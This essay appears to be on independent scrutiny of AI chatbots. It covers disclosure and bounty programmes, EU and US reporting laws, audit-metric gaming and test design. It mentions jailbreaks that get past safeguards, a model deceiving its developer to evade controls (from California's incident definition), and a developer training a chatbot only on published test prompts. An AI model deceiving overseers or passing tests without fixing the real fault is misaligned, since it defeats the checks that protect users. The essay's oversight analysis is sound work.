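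Her report names the product and gives the time of each test, the exact prompts, the failure rate and the company policy that the advice breaks. She adds tags to help the company judge how urgent the problem is. She sends the report to the coordination centre, which forwards it to the developer and to a pharmacy chain whose app uses the same model. Because flaws often carry over from one model to another, the centre also alerts rival developers.

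The developer reproduces the fault and changes the model or its instructions. The pharmacist then repeats her 50 chats and gets no bad answers. With only 50 chats, though, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 6 per cent. After an agreed delay, the centre publishes the report.

### What companies have adopted

AI companies have taken up parts of this plan, mainly by extending programmes that already paid people to find security holes. OpenAI's 2023 programme excluded the content of its models' responses. In March 2026 the company added a programme for safety problems, focused on AI agents. Under the AI programme it launched in October 2025, Google pays for security faults but asks people to report harmful content through the product. Anthropic has paid for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past its safeguards against help with weapons. The fault the pharmacist found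 could put a patient in hospital, but it doesn't fit well into any of these programmes.

Developers seem more willing to give access to evaluators they choose. Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Evaluators working under these agreements can find things that no member of the public could, but the agreements don't protect researchers who weren't invited.

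The proposal has 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Some worked for HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run disclosure programmes for other companies and would gain customers if the idea spread, so its drawbacks deserve close scrutiny.

### False reports, costs and misuse

Paying for reports attracts bad ones as well as good ones. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions, many written by AI. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg said that fewer than one in twenty reports described a real vulnerability. If each report takes an hour to check, the volunteers spend more than 20 hours for every real vulnerability they find.

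A large AI company can afford to check the reports outsiders send, but a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model may not be able to. If reports followed a standard form, software could rerun the prompts and set aside reports of failures it can't reproduce. But it would also set aside reports of rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, ten reruns will almost certainly miss it.

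Publishing a flaw can also help people exploit it. A prompt that gets one chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may work on others that haven't been fixed yet. That is a good reason to delay publication, and Longpre and colleagues would have the coordination centre wait longer when a flaw is sensitive. The case for delay is much weaker for the blood-thinner advice, which can hurt someone without anyone attacking the chatbot. While the report stays secret, patients don't know to distrust the answer. For flaws like this, I think the centre should warn the public early, even if it holds back the technical details.

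A safe harbour might also attract people who steal data and then call themselves researchers. The rules of engagement are supposed to deal with this by removing protection from anyone who breaks them. Even honest researchers are only partly protected, because a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A prosecutor could still bring a case against them, as could a user whose private chats they had exposed.

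### European data and American incident reports

Researchers in Europe can also request companies' internal data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The article covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Academics and others at research organisations apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be studying risks to society in the EU, such as harm to children or elections. The regulator checks the application and sends the company a request. The company can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. This route opened in October 2025.

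Another part of Article 40 covers data that is already public, and nonprofits can use it too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Its objections included X's ban on scraping by eligible researchers.

Article 40 covers chatbots only in part. X is a designated platform, so a researcher could in principle request the prompts behind January's Grok images and records of deleted images, data that the outside counts lacked. Grok's separate app and website probably fall outside X's designation. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation, but the duty to share data starts only when the Commission designates a service. Even if the Commission designated the search feature, it would be unclear whether researchers could request ordinary private conversations.

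American states have taken a different approach and require developers to report incidents to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
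- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

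Most of the harms that outsiders have documented fall below these thresholds. Adam Raine's death, as his parents describe it, involved one person and no stolen or escaped model. No one has identified any deaths or physical injuries caused by the 3 million Grok images. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is thousands of times the number in the law, but those people were not part of a single incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline would not qualify either.

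New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its final version largely follows California's law, so it will leave out much the same harms.

Outsiders will learn little even about the incidents that qualify, because California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. But the law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same state office, which could help a researcher who discovers one before the developer does.

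Another California law, SB 243, deals more directly with everyday harms. As passed in 2025, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. But that number could rise because more users were in crisis or because the chatbot had become better at responding to them. Anyone trying to tell which would also need to know how many conversations called for a referral.

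### How a platform can pass an audit without reducing harm

If regulators judge companies by a published score, companies have a reason to improve it in the cheapest way. Ofcom has proposed collecting safety measurements when platforms test their recommender systems. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, show mathematically how a platform could score well on such a measurement and still recommend as much harmful material as before.

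In their model, software gives every item a harm score from 0 to 1, and the platform must keep the average score of its recommendations below a limit:

average score = sum of (share of recommendations × item's score).

The platform can present the same harmful video in different ways, perhaps with another thumbnail or caption, and the software may score the versions differently. Burnat and Davidson's example has ten items, but the three in this table are enough to show the problem.

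| Item | Value to the platform | Software's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless video | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Harmful video, original version | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmful video, altered version | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Suppose the limit is 0.20. The altered version of the harmful video is worth the most to the platform and scores only 0.15, so the platform recommends it every time. The platform passes the audit even though every recommendation is harmful.

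Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to give each version the highest score that any version of the same item receives. Both versions of the harmful video now score 0.95. If the platform recommends it a share p of the time and the harmless video otherwise, it must satisfy

0.14 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p ≤ 0.20, which gives p ≤ 0.06/0.81 ≈ 7.4 per cent.

The share of harmful recommendations falls from 100 per cent to about 7 per cent, although the limit has not changed. The correction also gives the auditor a guarantee that does not depend on what the platform wants:

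share of harmful recommendations ≤ average corrected score / lowest corrected score of any harmful item.

In the full example, the lowest corrected score for a harmful item is 0.85, so at most 23.5 per cent (0.20/0.85) of the recommendations can be harmful on a platform that meets the limit.

The guarantee fails if the software cannot recognise a harmful item in any version. If every version of one video scored 0.05, the ceiling would be 0.20/0.05, or 400 per cent, from which the auditor learns nothing. The auditor also has to group the versions and label every one of them correctly. High average agreement among labellers is not enough, because a platform could recommend only the few versions they got wrong. It could also invent a version that is not on the auditor's list.

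Burnat and Davidson tested their method on invented data, so they have not shown that any platform games its scores this way. Their result is a warning to regulators who are about to choose a measurement.

The same weakness could affect chatbot tests. A developer could train its model to refuse the 60 prompts in *Fake Friend*, and the share of harmful answers would drop to zero even if the chatbot still gave a suicide plan to a child who worded the request differently. Testers could adapt Burnat and Davidson's correction by writing each request in several ways and grading the chatbot on its worst answer.

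### Publishing a test without spoiling it

Keeping the prompts secret would be the safest way to prevent this kind of gaming, but then nobody could check the test. Anthropic could object to the voting test only because it knew that the testers had used the API for part of it. Readers of *Fake Friend* could judge its prompts because CCDH published the full list. A regulator that fines companies has even more reason to be open, since a company should be able to contest the evidence against it.

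Testers can publish their method, their grading rule and half of their prompts, and withhold the other half. If a chatbot's harmful answers then fall from 40 to 5 per cent on the published half but only from 40 to 35 per cent on the hidden half, the developer has probably fixed the answers to the published prompts without fixing the underlying problem. If both halves improve by about the same amount, the improvement is more likely to be real. This works best if the testers divide the prompts at random, so that neither half is harder.

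Testers can't keep the hidden half of the prompts from the developer for long, because they have to type them into the developer's product. The company's logs record every prompt, so staff could find them or the company could use them in training. Opting out of training, as CCDH did, helps only if the company honours the choice, and outsiders can't check that. Testers should therefore write new prompts for each round and publish the old ones when it ends.
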